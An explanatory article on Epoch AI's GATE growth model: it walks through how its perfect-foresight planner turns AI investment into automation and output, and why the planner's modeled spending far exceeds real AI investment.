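# Perfect-foresight investors in economic models of AI automation

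## Growth models with an investor who knows the future

A growth model is a set of equations describing how much an economy produces and how that changes over time. Economists use these models to work out what happens when people save more, the workforce grows or a new technology arrives. In some recent growth models the new technology is AI, and spending on computers gradually enables them to do work that people would otherwise do. These models include a decision-maker who chooses how much to spend, and in some of them the decision-maker knows in advance exactly what the spending will bring about.

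The best-developed example is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which the research organization Epoch AI released in March 2025. "Endogenous" means that growth results from choices inside the model rather than from an outside assumption. GATE's imagined investor begins by putting about a fifth of world output into AI, while real investors put in less than one percent.

### Consumption now or output later

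The economic half of GATE follows a standard design, the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model. Frank Ramsey set out its central idea in 1928, and the economists David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans extended it in the 1960s. A household owns the economy's capital, such as machines and buildings, and combines it with labor to produce output each year. The household can consume that output or turn it into more capital, which raises later output but wears out over time. It chooses how much to save each year, over an endless future, to maximize its lifetime satisfaction, whereas in the simpler Solow–Swan model it saves a fixed fraction of its income. Suppose $100 of extra capital would return $105 next year, after wear. The household invests only if it values $105 next year more than $100 now. It values next year's money less because it is impatient and because, if it expects to be richer by then, an extra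 dollar will matter less to it. The required return is the yearly return that just makes up for both effects. While capital earns more than this, the household benefits from saving more. As capital accumulates, its return falls toward the required level.

These models use a representative household, a single average household that stands in for everyone. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out how consumption is distributed. If AI doubled total consumption, the representative household would be equally well off whether a few people received all of the gain or everyone shared it.

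GATE also has a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates all of the economy's output to maximize the household's welfare and is the model's only investor. Economists use a planner as a shortcut because, under textbook conditions (competitive markets, and no costs or benefits that fall on outsiders), self-interested buyers and sellers also reach an efficient allocation. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) explain in *GATE*, the technical paper on the model, that they chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work, such as how strongly companies will compete. They think the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive. They make an exception for research, because a company that pays for a discovery rarely captures all of its benefits, whereas the planner counts them all. Using a planner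 also means that GATE has no AI companies, wages or interest rates, so nobody can check its predictions against real market prices.

GATE assumes that the planner has perfect foresight, meaning that it knows the whole future path of the economy under each possible plan. This is a much stronger assumption than having an accurate forecast. For any budget it might choose, the planner knows when AI will become able to do each task and how much the economy will then produce, and it picks the best of these futures before spending anything.

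Growth models commonly assume that investors know the future. This probably does little harm when the investment is another factory of a familiar kind, but it is harder to justify for AI that can do every job, because nobody has yet seen the returns. In its model's documentation, Epoch AI describes investors who are completely certain about the future path of automation, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Investors have this certainty by default, unless the user turns on an optional feature that removes it.

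### Compute, and automation as a takeover of tasks

The planner's AI spending mostly buys compute, the computation used to create and run AI systems. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. In Epoch AI's figures, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, costs about $40,000 and performs around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The largest training run at GATE's starting point, the beginning of 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would take one H100 about 1,600 years at full speed.

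Algorithms matter as well as chips, because researchers keep finding ones that do the same job with less computation. GATE accounts for this with "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new method halves the computation that a job requires, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

Developers use compute to train an AI system, which determines what it can do, and then to run it (often called inference), which is when it does useful work. The case for building an economic model around compute rests on scaling laws, which are relationships researchers have found between the compute that goes into a system and how well it performs. GATE extends the idea from test performance to jobs by assuming that, with enough effective compute, AI becomes able to do any task that people now do for pay.

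In this kind of model, the economy's work is a long list of tasks, and automation means AI taking over those tasks. At any moment, AI can perform some fraction of them. More training compute raises that fraction. More compute for running the systems puts more "digital workers" on each task AI can perform, where one digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much work as one person. Full automation occurs when AI can perform every task.

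Nearly everything in GATE follows from how much faster the digital workforce can grow than the human one. The digital workforce grows as fast as people can build chips and improve algorithms, while the human workforce grows slowly whatever anyone spends. An economy can therefore accumulate labor much as it accumulates machines. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold this process back. A restaurant in which software takes the bookings, orders the food and does the accounts still serves only as many dinners as its cooks can make. This is called task complementarity, and the value of partial automation depends heavily on how strong it is.

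GATE's list of tasks is heavily simplified. The tasks differ only in how hard they are to automate, with no distinction between manual and mental work, and no new kinds of work appear over time. Erdil and colleagues list both points among the model's limitations. Some economists expect new tasks to keep people employed indefinitely, as has happened after earlier waves of automation, but GATE excludes that outcome.

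### Where GATE came from and what is in it

Ege Erdil started the project and built the first prototype. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economic side, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the work. The other main contributors were Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett. Epoch AI published the paper with an interactive version on its website, where anyone can adjust the assumptions and see how the results change.

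The model was meant to give economists and AI researchers, whose views were very far apart, something in common to argue about. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, an essay on what they had learned from the model, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years, with others who think world output could plausibly grow by more than 30 percent every year.

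GATE has three parts:

- AI development. The planner spends money on chips, chip factories and data centers, and on research into better hardware and better algorithms. Together these determine the stock of effective compute.
- Automation. The planner divides the compute between training and running AI systems. The division determines what fraction of tasks AI is able to do and how many digital workers are available to do them.
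- The wider economy. Digital workers, people, ordinary capital and (if the user wishes) a fixed resource such as land combine to produce the world's output. The planner then splits that output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI, and the AI share goes back into the first part.

The three parts form a loop in which spending on AI raises output and higher output allows more spending. GATE also includes constraints on this loop. Building up compute quickly costs much more than building it slowly, research has diminishing returns, and heat limits how much computing the planet can sustain.

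Erdil and his co-authors call GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. The best-known climate example is DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and the warming damages production. A planner takes these effects into account when deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions. DICE is "integrated" because it combines climate science with economics, and "assessment" refers to its use in judging policies. GATE has the same structure but models the engineering of AI instead of the climate.

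*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) combines the two lines of work by adding AI to DICE and calculating how much of the world's output a planner should invest in it. In the first of its two scenarios, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology did, and output per person grows by around 2.1 percent a year in the second half of this century. In the second, AI is a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. With little climate policy, the best investment rate in 2100 is 3.3 percent of output in the first scenario and 5.1 percent in the second. Holding warming to 2°C raises these rates to 3.7 and 12.7 percent, because AI adds more to output when climate change does less damage to the economy.

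All of these rates are below GATE's, although both models have a planner who maximizes welfare. Such a planner is therefore not enough to produce an enormous investment figure, and much depends on what the planner foresees. In GATE's default run, the world economy is already growing by 23 percent a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

### The puzzle

In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, starts at about $110 trillion. In the post announcing the model, Epoch AI reported that with default settings the planner immediately assigns 20 percent of world output to AI development, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho later put the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of GWP. The planner spends most of this money well before AI produces much of value. It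 moves resources from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centers because it knows what full automation will be worth.

Actual spending is far smaller. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for the vast majority of spending on AI infrastructure. Their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, was $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). That is about a third of one percent of world output, and it includes assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that five technology giants were on course to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which is still only about three quarters of a percent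 of world output.

The gap may mean that the world is passing up an extraordinary opportunity, or that the planner holds false beliefs or can do things that no real investor can. Potlogea and Ho write that it is "not entirely clear" to them why the gap is so large. They consider several explanations, including that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still lean toward the view that the world is missing an opportunity, and think the result should move people at least somewhat toward believing that current investment is too low, though they add that any harms from AI development have to be weighed against this.

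In the announcement, Epoch AI called the $20 trillion figure unrealistic. It attributed such results to the assumption that AI without a body can replace human labor in every task, when in practice many tasks will probably also require robots. It also noted that GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth even faster. In the documentation, Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs hold only if its assumptions do and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. It considers them more useful for understanding how the parts of an AI transition interact than for the specific numbers.

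Some results may also be computational errors. The planner's problem is too complicated to solve by hand, so a computer searches for the best plan step by step, and for some settings the search goes wrong. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

In its *2025 impact report*, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it was aware of, but wrote that the model still needed to be calibrated with real-world data and tuned until its predictions were realistic. GATE's default settings come from published estimates and expert opinion, but most were chosen individually, so even if each is sensible, the whole model may not reproduce what investors actually do. Erdil and colleagues suggest that other researchers adjust the settings until the model matches current spending on compute.

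## How GATE turns spending into automated work

GATE's planner can divide its AI spending among computing hardware, research into better hardware and research into better software. Equations determine everything that follows. They have more than forty settings, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, but the chain of cause and effect is fairly simple. Suppose the planner spends an extra $1 billion on AI in 2025, the model's first year.

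### Buying chips

Over a year, an H100 performs about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or roughly 10<sup>18</sup> for each dollar of its price. This is hardware efficiency, or *H*. If the planner spends its billion dollars on chips, it gets another 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year, minus a steep penalty for expanding quickly. The total stock of compute then changes as follows:

change in *Q* per year = *H* × *I* − 0.3 × *Q*

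*Q* is the stock, in FLOP a year, and *I* is spending on hardware after the penalty. The last term means that 30 percent of the stock wears out every year, so half of any purchase is gone in a little over two years. Epoch AI took this rate from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where graphics chips failed after about 2.8 years on average. Ordinary capital loses only 6.5 percent a year.

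Heat limits the stock of usable compute, which levels off near 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP a year however much hardware the planner buys. That is roughly what the most efficient possible chips of today's type could do with 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth. The limit is about 20 billion times the compute the model starts with, so it has almost no effect in the early years.

### Paying for research

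The planner could instead spend the billion on research. One equation, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's work on research and growth, covers both hardware efficiency (*H*) and software efficiency (*S*). Software efficiency is the number of FLOP that would have been necessary in early 2025 to do what one FLOP does now, so it starts at 1. If *E* stands for either kind of efficiency and *R* for yearly spending on that kind of research, then:

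growth rate of *E* = θ × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *E*<sup>−φ</sup> × Λ

θ is a constant that makes the equation match the progress people were making in 2025. The other three terms describe different ways in which research gets harder.

- λ describes crowding. At its default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and part of any extra money goes into higher prices for research instead of more of it. Epoch AI multiplied an estimate of 0.4 for the first effect, from the development of the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35 for the second.
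- φ describes the using-up of easy ideas. The more efficient the technology already is, the slower the next improvement comes.
- Λ describes a ceiling. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 as efficiency approaches its maximum, which is 100,000 times the starting level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. Every tenfold gain takes away a fifth of the original growth rate for hardware and a quarter for software.

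The model starts with $100 billion a year of hardware research, which improves efficiency by 27.5 percent a year, and $5 billion a year of software research, which improves it by 70 percent a year. An extra $1 billion a year raises the hardware rate to only 27.54 percent but the software rate to 71.8 percent, because it adds 1 percent to the hardware budget and 20 percent to the software budget. The $5 billion is Epoch AI's rough guess, based on an assumed 50,000 AI researchers costing $100,000 a year each.

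Effective compute is the usable stock multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling software efficiency immediately doubles effective compute. A gain in hardware efficiency takes longer to have its full effect because it applies only to new chips, and the planner replaces the old ones gradually.

Epoch AI has published two sets of values for φ, and they differ enough to affect results. The technical paper gives 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software. The documentation for the online version gives the ratio of λ to φ as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, which makes φ about 0.027 and 0.11. Both sets are based on the same published estimates of this ratio, but Epoch AI interprets them as returns to researchers' labor in the paper and as returns to money in the documentation. If spending on software research stays at $5 billion a year, the first tenfold gain in efficiency slows progress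 from 70 percent a year to about 25 percent with the paper's value, or about 41 percent with the documentation's. Epoch AI lists the returns to research among the settings that matter most, and anyone using the website probably gets the documentation's values, with which progress slows less.

Other discrepancies are less serious. A table in the paper gives λ for software as 0.0625, but the text, the paper's calculations and the documentation all use 0.14, so the table has apparently swapped the default with the bottom of the range. The paper also gives two values for the ceiling on software efficiency, 10,000 and 100,000, while the documentation gives 10,000.

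### Training makes more tasks possible

The planner can use the added effective compute for training. GATE treats all training as one continuous run that grows each year by whatever compute the planner assigns to it. Real developers train many separate systems, but their runs have been growing so fast that the latest ones account for most of the total training compute. In the model, chips wear out but the training total never shrinks. Developers can copy a trained system as often as they like, so they need compute to train it only once, while running it takes compute every time.

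At the starting run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, AI can already do 10 percent of tasks. Epoch AI chose 10 percent partly because it makes the model's demand for compute similar to the historical share of world output that went to computing. More training has no effect on this fraction until the run passes a threshold. Beyond the threshold, the fraction rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, *C*, until it reaches 100 percent:

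fraction of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log *C* − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6)

The logarithms are to base 10, so new automation begins at about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP and is complete at 10<sup>36.5</sup>. In between, each tenfold increase in training compute automates about another 15 percent of all tasks.

The upper figure comes from a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Epoch AI considers the figure highly uncertain and allows values from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>.

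The lower figure depends on the "FLOP gap", a concept Tom Davidson introduced in 2023. Going from the starting run to full automation takes 10.8 tenfold increases in training compute. The FLOP gap fraction is the share of this distance, on a logarithmic scale, over which automation takes place. Its default is 0.55, or about 5.9 tenfold increases, and subtracting 5.9 from the exponent for full automation, 36.5, gives 30.6. The evidence for 0.55 is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Some researchers expected AI to be able to automate a substantial amount of work within about ten years, and on recent trends training runs would reach around 10<sup>30.5</sup> FLOP in that time. The paper elsewhere gives 0.52, which would roughly double the training compute needed before new automation begins. At recent rates of progress, that would delay it by less than half a year.

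### The inference multiplier

The threshold is much closer than it looks, because a system can make up for some missing training by using more compute when it runs. A chess program can search more moves ahead, and a language model can write many answers and pick the best. GATE represents this with an inference multiplier, ι, which is the factor by which running compute can rise on a task that needs it:

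*C* = *C*<sub>T</sub> × ι<sup>1/*m*</sup>

*C*<sub>T</sub> is the actual size of the training run, and *C* is the amount used in the automation formula. By default, *m* is 2, so a hundredfold increase in running compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. The multiplier on running compute can go up to 100,000, and at that limit a training run counts as about 316 times larger.

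New automation begins when the actual training run reaches about 10<sup>28.1</sup> FLOP, or 230 times its starting size. The model's initial compute, 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year, could supply this in little more than a year if the planner used all of it for training. Full automation requires 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, or 200 million times the starting size. Better algorithms can contribute at most a factor of 10,000, so physical computation has to grow at least 20,000-fold.

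Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the training run GATE starts from. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from GATE's starting point, and algorithms improved by 70 percent a year, training would reach the threshold around the middle of 2027. The planner spends trillions of dollars to get through the range beyond the threshold sooner, although reaching the threshold itself doesn't require that much.

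These dates depend heavily on the settings. With the default settings, the training run must grow to 230 times its starting size before AI can do any new tasks. The table shows how this multiple changes when one setting moves to either end of Epoch AI's range and the rest stay at their defaults.

| Setting (range) | Bottom of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation (10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP) | 6 | 24,000 |
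| FLOP gap fraction (0.4 to 0.8) | 9,600 | Automation begins at once |
| Largest inference multiplier (10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup>) | 2,300 | 23 |
| Exchange rate between running and training, *m* (1 to 4) | Automation begins at once | 4,100 |

So the same equations can describe a world where new automation is already under way in 2025 or one where it is still far off. A planner with perfect foresight knows which world it is in.

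### Running AI supplies digital workers

The compute that the planner does not use for training runs the systems that already exist. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute that the planner gives to that task, divided by the compute it takes to match one person there. GATE ranks tasks from 0 (the easiest to automate) to 1 (the hardest). For a task of rank *i*, matching one person takes at least:

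10<sup>15 + 9*i*</sup> FLOP a year

On the easiest task, a digital worker needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a year, an estimate based on early software for recognizing printed characters. One H100 could do the work of about 30 million people at that task. On the hardest task, a digital worker needs a billion times more computation, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year, or about 30 H100s. Epoch AI derived the larger figure from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, then raised it because the brain is unusually efficient.

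With these numbers, digital labor is almost unlimited at the start on the tasks that AI can already do. If the planner spread the initial compute evenly over the easiest tenth of tasks, it would have around three trillion digital workers on them, compared with 3.6 billion human workers in the whole economy. The planner would gain almost nothing by adding more digital workers to these tasks, and much more by training AI to do new ones.

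A newly possible task is expensive at first because AI can do it only with the maximum inference multiplier. The task at rank 0.3, for example, requires at least about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a year, or 50 cents' worth of chips at 2025 prices. When AI first becomes able to do it, the requirement is 100,000 times higher, so a digital worker needs $50,000 worth of chips. Each tenfold increase in the size of the training run then cuts the requirement a hundredfold, until it reaches the 50-cent minimum after a 316-fold increase.

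AI may therefore become able to do every task well before it is economical to use it for all of them. When AI first masters the hardest task, running a single digital worker on it takes 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP a year, ten times the total compute available at the start of the model. Better chips and algorithms will have made computation far cheaper by then, but the planner still assigns AI to a task only when the extra output is worth the compute.

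### From workers to output

GATE combines labor and capital with a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in growth economics:

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>0.65</sup> × *K*<sup>0.35</sup>

*Y* is world output, *K* is ordinary capital and *L* is the "labor composite", a single measure of all the work that people and digital workers do. *A* represents all other technology. With these exponents, doubling capital alone raises output by 27 percent, doubling labor alone raises it by 57 percent, and doubling both doubles it. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but its exponent is zero by default.

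On a task that AI can do, human and digital workers simply add together. On any other task only people count. The model then combines the tasks into the labor composite:

*L* = (average of *x*<sup>ρ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *x* is the amount of labor on a task, and ρ describes task complementarity. The default for ρ is −0.65, about midway between the values implied by the lowest and highest of a set of published estimates. Because ρ is negative, the more labor a task has, the less it adds to the average. Raising the average to the power 1/ρ, which is also negative, turns a large average into a small composite. The tasks with the least labor therefore determine most of the result, as the cooks do in the restaurant that has automated everything else.

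Suppose no tasks are automated and every task has one unit of labor, so the labor composite is 1. Then AI starts providing unlimited labor on 30 percent of tasks.

1. The automated tasks drop out of the average, which falls from 1 to 0.7. Raising 0.7 to the power 1/ρ gives a composite of 1.73.
2. The people who used to do those tasks move to the other 70 percent. Each remaining task now has 1/0.7, or 1.43, units of labor, which raises the composite to about 2.5.
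3. Output rises by a factor of 2.5<sup>0.65</sup>, or about 1.8, if the amount of capital stays the same.

So an endless supply of free labor for nearly a third of all tasks does not even double output, because people still have to do the rest. (Epoch AI's paper has a similar example, with a third of tasks and a ρ of −0.5, and says that output rises 2.25-fold. That figure is actually for the labor composite, and output would rise about 1.7-fold.)

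As automation spreads, each additional task becomes more valuable. The table repeats the calculation for other fractions of tasks and gives the training run size at which AI can first do them. The last two columns compare the economy with one that has no automation.

| Tasks AI can do | Training run, relative to the start | Labor composite | Output before capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
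| 30% | 4,800 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 2 million | 21 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 44 million | 345 | 45 |
| 100% | 200 million | No limit | No limit |

Raising the share of automated tasks from 10 to 30 percent increases output by about half, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent multiplies output by six. Most of the gain comes at the end, when the last human bottlenecks disappear, so a planner that foresees reaching that point has a strong reason to automate quickly.

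The table gives upper limits, since digital workers for newly automated tasks are expensive at first and limited in number. Modest automation can still produce very high growth if it happens fast. If the share of tasks AI performs rose from 10 to 30 percent in two years and output reached the limit in the table, output would grow by 23 percent a year. In GATE's default run, Potlogea and Ho found that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had not expected effects this large so far ahead of full automation.

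The gains from partial automation depend considerably on ρ. At −5, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the tasks left to people are a much tighter bottleneck, and unlimited labor on 30 percent of tasks raises output only 1.3-fold. At −0.2, the top of the range, it raises output fourfold. Full automation removes the bottleneck at any value of ρ, so a user who makes tasks more complementary reduces the early gains but not the eventual gains from full automation.

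Capital then adds to the gains. At the model's starting values, an extra dollar of ordinary capital produces about 8.6 cents of output a year, before depreciation. In the 30 percent example, it produces more than 15 cents because there is more labor to use each machine. This gives the planner a reason to build more machines. Once capital has grown in proportion to output, output has risen by the full factor of 2.5.

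After full automation, the planner can expand labor and capital together, so a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce. Doubling both labor and capital doubles output. Economists call this AK growth, after a simple model in which output is proportional to capital and growth can continue without new inventions.

### What does not change

Several things stay fixed throughout a run, most importantly *A*, the technology outside AI. No matter how many digital workers there are, they never discover a better drug, crop or manufacturing process that would let the economy produce more from the same labor and capital. Epoch AI left such discoveries out partly because, if AI could also speed up research in general, growth might accelerate until consumption became infinite, and the planner would have no sensible way to compare plans.

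The list of tasks and their order are also fixed. The planner can bring automation forward by spending more, but it cannot automate a valuable task before an easier one. When AI has reached the end of the list, training has no further use in the model and drops to zero. In reality, AI might go on to do valuable work that no person can do, and Epoch AI warns that the model probably predicts poorly around and after full automation.

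In GATE, training requires only compute. The model leaves out the supply of training data and the difficulty of moving data between chips fast enough. According to the paper, this difficulty could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. New automation in GATE begins at the lower end of that range.

In GATE, physical work requires no extra equipment. Once AI can lay bricks, the planner can add bricklayers by running more software, without buying robots.

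## Perfect foresight and its alternatives

GATE's equations determine what any spending plan would achieve. How much the planner spends also depends on how much of this it knows beforehand. Let *x* be a plan, meaning the planner's choices for every future year, and let *P*(*x*) be the path the economy would follow under that plan. The planner has perfect foresight if it knows *P*(*x*) with certainty for every possible *x*.

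Models of markets with many small investors usually assume only that each investor knows the prices that will actually occur and takes them as given. The investor doesn't need to know what would have happened if everyone had behaved differently.

### One program, five investors

Suppose an AI program costs $10 trillion now, yields nothing for eight years and then yields $5 trillion a year forever. Five investors consider it, each discounting future income at 8 percent a year.

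The first investor has perfect foresight. If the income started today, it would be worth 5 / 0.08, or $62.5 trillion. The eight-year delay multiplies this by e<sup>−0.08 × 8</sup>, or 0.53, which leaves about $33 trillion. The investor pays the $10 trillion at once, for a net gain of about $23 trillion.

The second investor has rational expectations, an idea that the economist John Muth introduced in 1961, and knows the true odds of every outcome but not which one will happen. If the program either works as described or yields nothing, it is worth $33 trillion times the chance that it works, so it breaks even at a chance of about 30 percent. An investor who dislikes risk would want a higher chance. When only one outcome is possible, rational expectations and perfect foresight are the same thing. Both rule out mistaken beliefs, such as feeling sure that the program will work when its true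 chance is 20 percent.

The third investor also knows the odds but expects to learn more. Say the chance of success is 20 percent, so that paying the full $10 trillion now would lose $3.4 trillion on average. But suppose a trial costing $1 trillion would show within a year whether the program works. The other $9 trillion would fall due only then, and the income would start eight years after that. The investor now gains $3.4 trillion on average, because a failure costs it only the trial. Even at odds of 50 percent it does better to start with the trial, and it pays the whole $10 trillion immediately only if the chance of success is above about 83 percent. An investor can therefore be quite optimistic about AI and still spend a tenth as much at first as one with perfect foresight. (GATE's optional uncertainty feature gives the planner known odds and lets it learn.)

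The fourth has a limited planning horizon. It predicts the next few years correctly and ignores everything after them. The table shows how much it values the program's income.

| Years the investor looks ahead | Value of the income it counts |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing |
| 10 | $4.9 trillion |
| 15 | $14.1 trillion |
| 20 | $20.3 trillion |
| 40 | $30.4 trillion |
| No limit | $33.0 trillion |

An investor who looks five years ahead sees the program's cost but no return. Waiting doesn't help, because the program takes eight years to pay off whenever it starts. Without the option to sell, only an investor who looks at least twelve and a half years ahead would go through with it. But an investor who cares only about the next five years could plan to sell the program in year five, when a buyer who foresees the income would pay up to $49 trillion. Short horizons therefore hold back investment only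 if the likely buyers have them too, or if there is no way to sell.

The fifth investor makes no predictions and follows a rule, such as spending half of last year's revenue. This program has no revenue yet, so the investor spends nothing on it and the program never earns any. If the investor had other AI products that earned a steady $100 billion a year, it could spend $50 billion a year under the rule and would need 200 years to put $10 trillion into the program. A rule like this can pay to expand a product that already sells, but the money comes too late for a program that earns revenue only after most of the spending is done.

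### What GATE's planner maximizes

Each year, the planner in GATE divides the world's output five ways: consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. It looks for the plan that makes the following total as large as possible:

welfare = sum over all future years *t* of e<sup>−(β − *n*)*t*</sup> × (*c*<sup>1−η</sup> − 1) / (1 − η)

Here *c* is consumption per person in year *t*, β is the discount rate (5 percent a year) and *n* is population growth (0.25 percent a year). The planner gives each person's satisfaction 5 percent less weight for every year into the future. Since the population grows by 0.25 percent a year, the weight on its total satisfaction falls by 4.75 percent a year.

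The last setting, the curvature η, determines how quickly the satisfaction from an extra dollar falls as a person's consumption rises. That satisfaction is proportional to *c*<sup>−η</sup>, where *c* is consumption. With the default η of 1.45, doubling someone's consumption reduces the satisfaction from an extra dollar to 37 percent of what it was.

When η is above 1, satisfaction also has an upper limit. At the default η, a tenfold increase in today's consumption gives the household 65 percent of the extra satisfaction it could ever gain, and a hundredfold increase gives 87 percent. The planner therefore gains much more from making the household rich soon than from making it extremely rich later.

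η also describes the household's attitude to risk. At η = 1.45, the household would be barely willing to accept a coin toss that permanently either doubled its consumption or cut it by 41 percent. A planner with perfect foresight faces no uncertainty, so in GATE's default version η matters only because the household gets richer over time.

### The required return

These preferences determine how much an investment has to earn. Suppose the planner takes one dollar from consumption now and invests it at a yearly return of *r*, while consumption per person grows at rate *g*.

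1. Giving up the dollar costs the household *c*<sup>−η</sup> in satisfaction.
2. After *t* years the dollar has become e<sup>*rt*</sup> dollars. By then consumption per person has grown by a factor of e<sup>*gt*</sup>, so each of those dollars adds only *c*<sup>−η</sup> × e<sup>−η*gt*</sup>.
3. Impatience reduces the value of this by a further factor of e<sup>−β*t*</sup>. Population growth makes no difference, because there are more people to benefit but each gets a smaller part of the money.
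4. The benefit is therefore *c*<sup>−η</sup> × e<sup>(*r* − β − η*g*)*t*</sup>. It equals the cost when the exponent is zero.

The required return is the value of *r* at which this happens:

required return = β + η*g*

If consumption per person isn't growing, the planner requires a return of 5 percent. If it grows by 2 percent a year, the required return is 7.9 percent, close to the 8 percent that the five investors used. If it grows by 10 percent a year, the required return is 19.5 percent, and the $10 trillion program is worth only $5.4 trillion. The planner would turn the program down if consumption per person grew faster than about 7 percent a year.

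Foreseeing a boom can also discourage investment. A household that expects to be much richer in ten years would like to consume some of that wealth now, but investing requires it to consume less today. GATE's planner foresees such a boom and still invests trillions at the start, so the returns it foresees must be high enough to outweigh the desire to consume sooner.

The 5 percent for β is probably too high. Epoch AI based it on a recommended social discount rate of 3.5 percent and on the rates of 3 to 7 percent that developed countries tend to use. Governments use these rates to compare a dollar now with a dollar later, and the rates normally include an allowance for people getting richer. GATE uses the figure for impatience alone and then adds η*g*, so it probably counts growth twice. Correcting this would lower β and make the planner more willing to invest, which would widen the gap between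 modeled and actual spending.

The evidence for η is better. Epoch AI started from a collection of 2,735 published estimates of how readily households shift consumption over time. The average US estimate implies an η of about 1.7. Households in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption, so Epoch AI chose a lower η for a model in which everyone becomes rich.

### How the computer finds the plan

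Each year the planner chooses four shares of output (the fifth is whatever remains) and the share of compute that goes to training. Once those are set, a formula gives the best way to spread workers and digital workers over the tasks, so the computer doesn't have to search for it. The plan covers 160 years, so the computer has to find 800 numbers, five for each year.

It does this by gradient descent, the same general method developers use to train AI systems. The computer starts from a guess at all 800 numbers and calculates the household's welfare. It then works out how a small change in each number would affect welfare, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises welfare, and repeats this until the improvements become tiny or it reaches a set number of rounds. The result is a single plan made at the start, which the planner never revises because nothing unexpected happens.

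GATE reports only the first 80 of the 160 years, since the later ones are misleading. In the last year of any finite plan, investing is pointless because no later year can benefit. A few years earlier, a data center already looks like a poor purchase, because the plan ends before the data center wears out. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these distortions, known as end effects, in models that plan a country's energy supply. Near the end of the plan, such models favor gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind and solar power, which are expensive to build and cheap to run. Crediting each asset with its remaining value at the end can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. The more reliable solution is to continue the plan well beyond the years of interest, as GATE does. By year 160, a person's satisfaction has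 only about 0.03 percent of its present weight in the planner's total, compared with about 2 percent in year 80. Epoch AI tried horizons more than twice as long as the reported period, and the results hardly changed.

A more serious problem is that gradient descent can stop too early. It finds a plan that no small change would improve, though a very different plan might be better, rather as a walker in fog can mistake a foothill for the summit. GATE seems especially exposed to this. Most of the gains come near full automation, so a little more AI spending may look worthless when a great deal more would pay off handsomely. The published paper still contains a drafting note in brackets about describing any steps taken against this problem, and no description follows. It does report two checks on the result:

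- The computer solves the problem again using much simpler plans, with one unchanging set of choices before automation, another during partial automation, and so on. The full search could have picked any of these plans. If one of them gives higher welfare, the full search has gone wrong.
- The second check deals with the ceiling on satisfaction. When consumption is enormous, changing the plan barely affects welfare, and the computer can't tell which direction is better. It therefore solves a version in which satisfaction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption above a certain level. Then it scores the resulting plan with the original formula. If this plan beats the original one, the original search has failed.

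Either check can expose a bad plan, but passing both doesn't prove that a plan is the best one.

### When a market would choose the same plan

No real planner controls the world's output, so it matters whether companies and households would choose the same plan on their own. In a competitive market where everyone foresees future prices, households save until the interest rate equals β + η*g*. Companies invest until the last dollar they put into each kind of asset earns that interest rate. The planner's best plan meets the same conditions.

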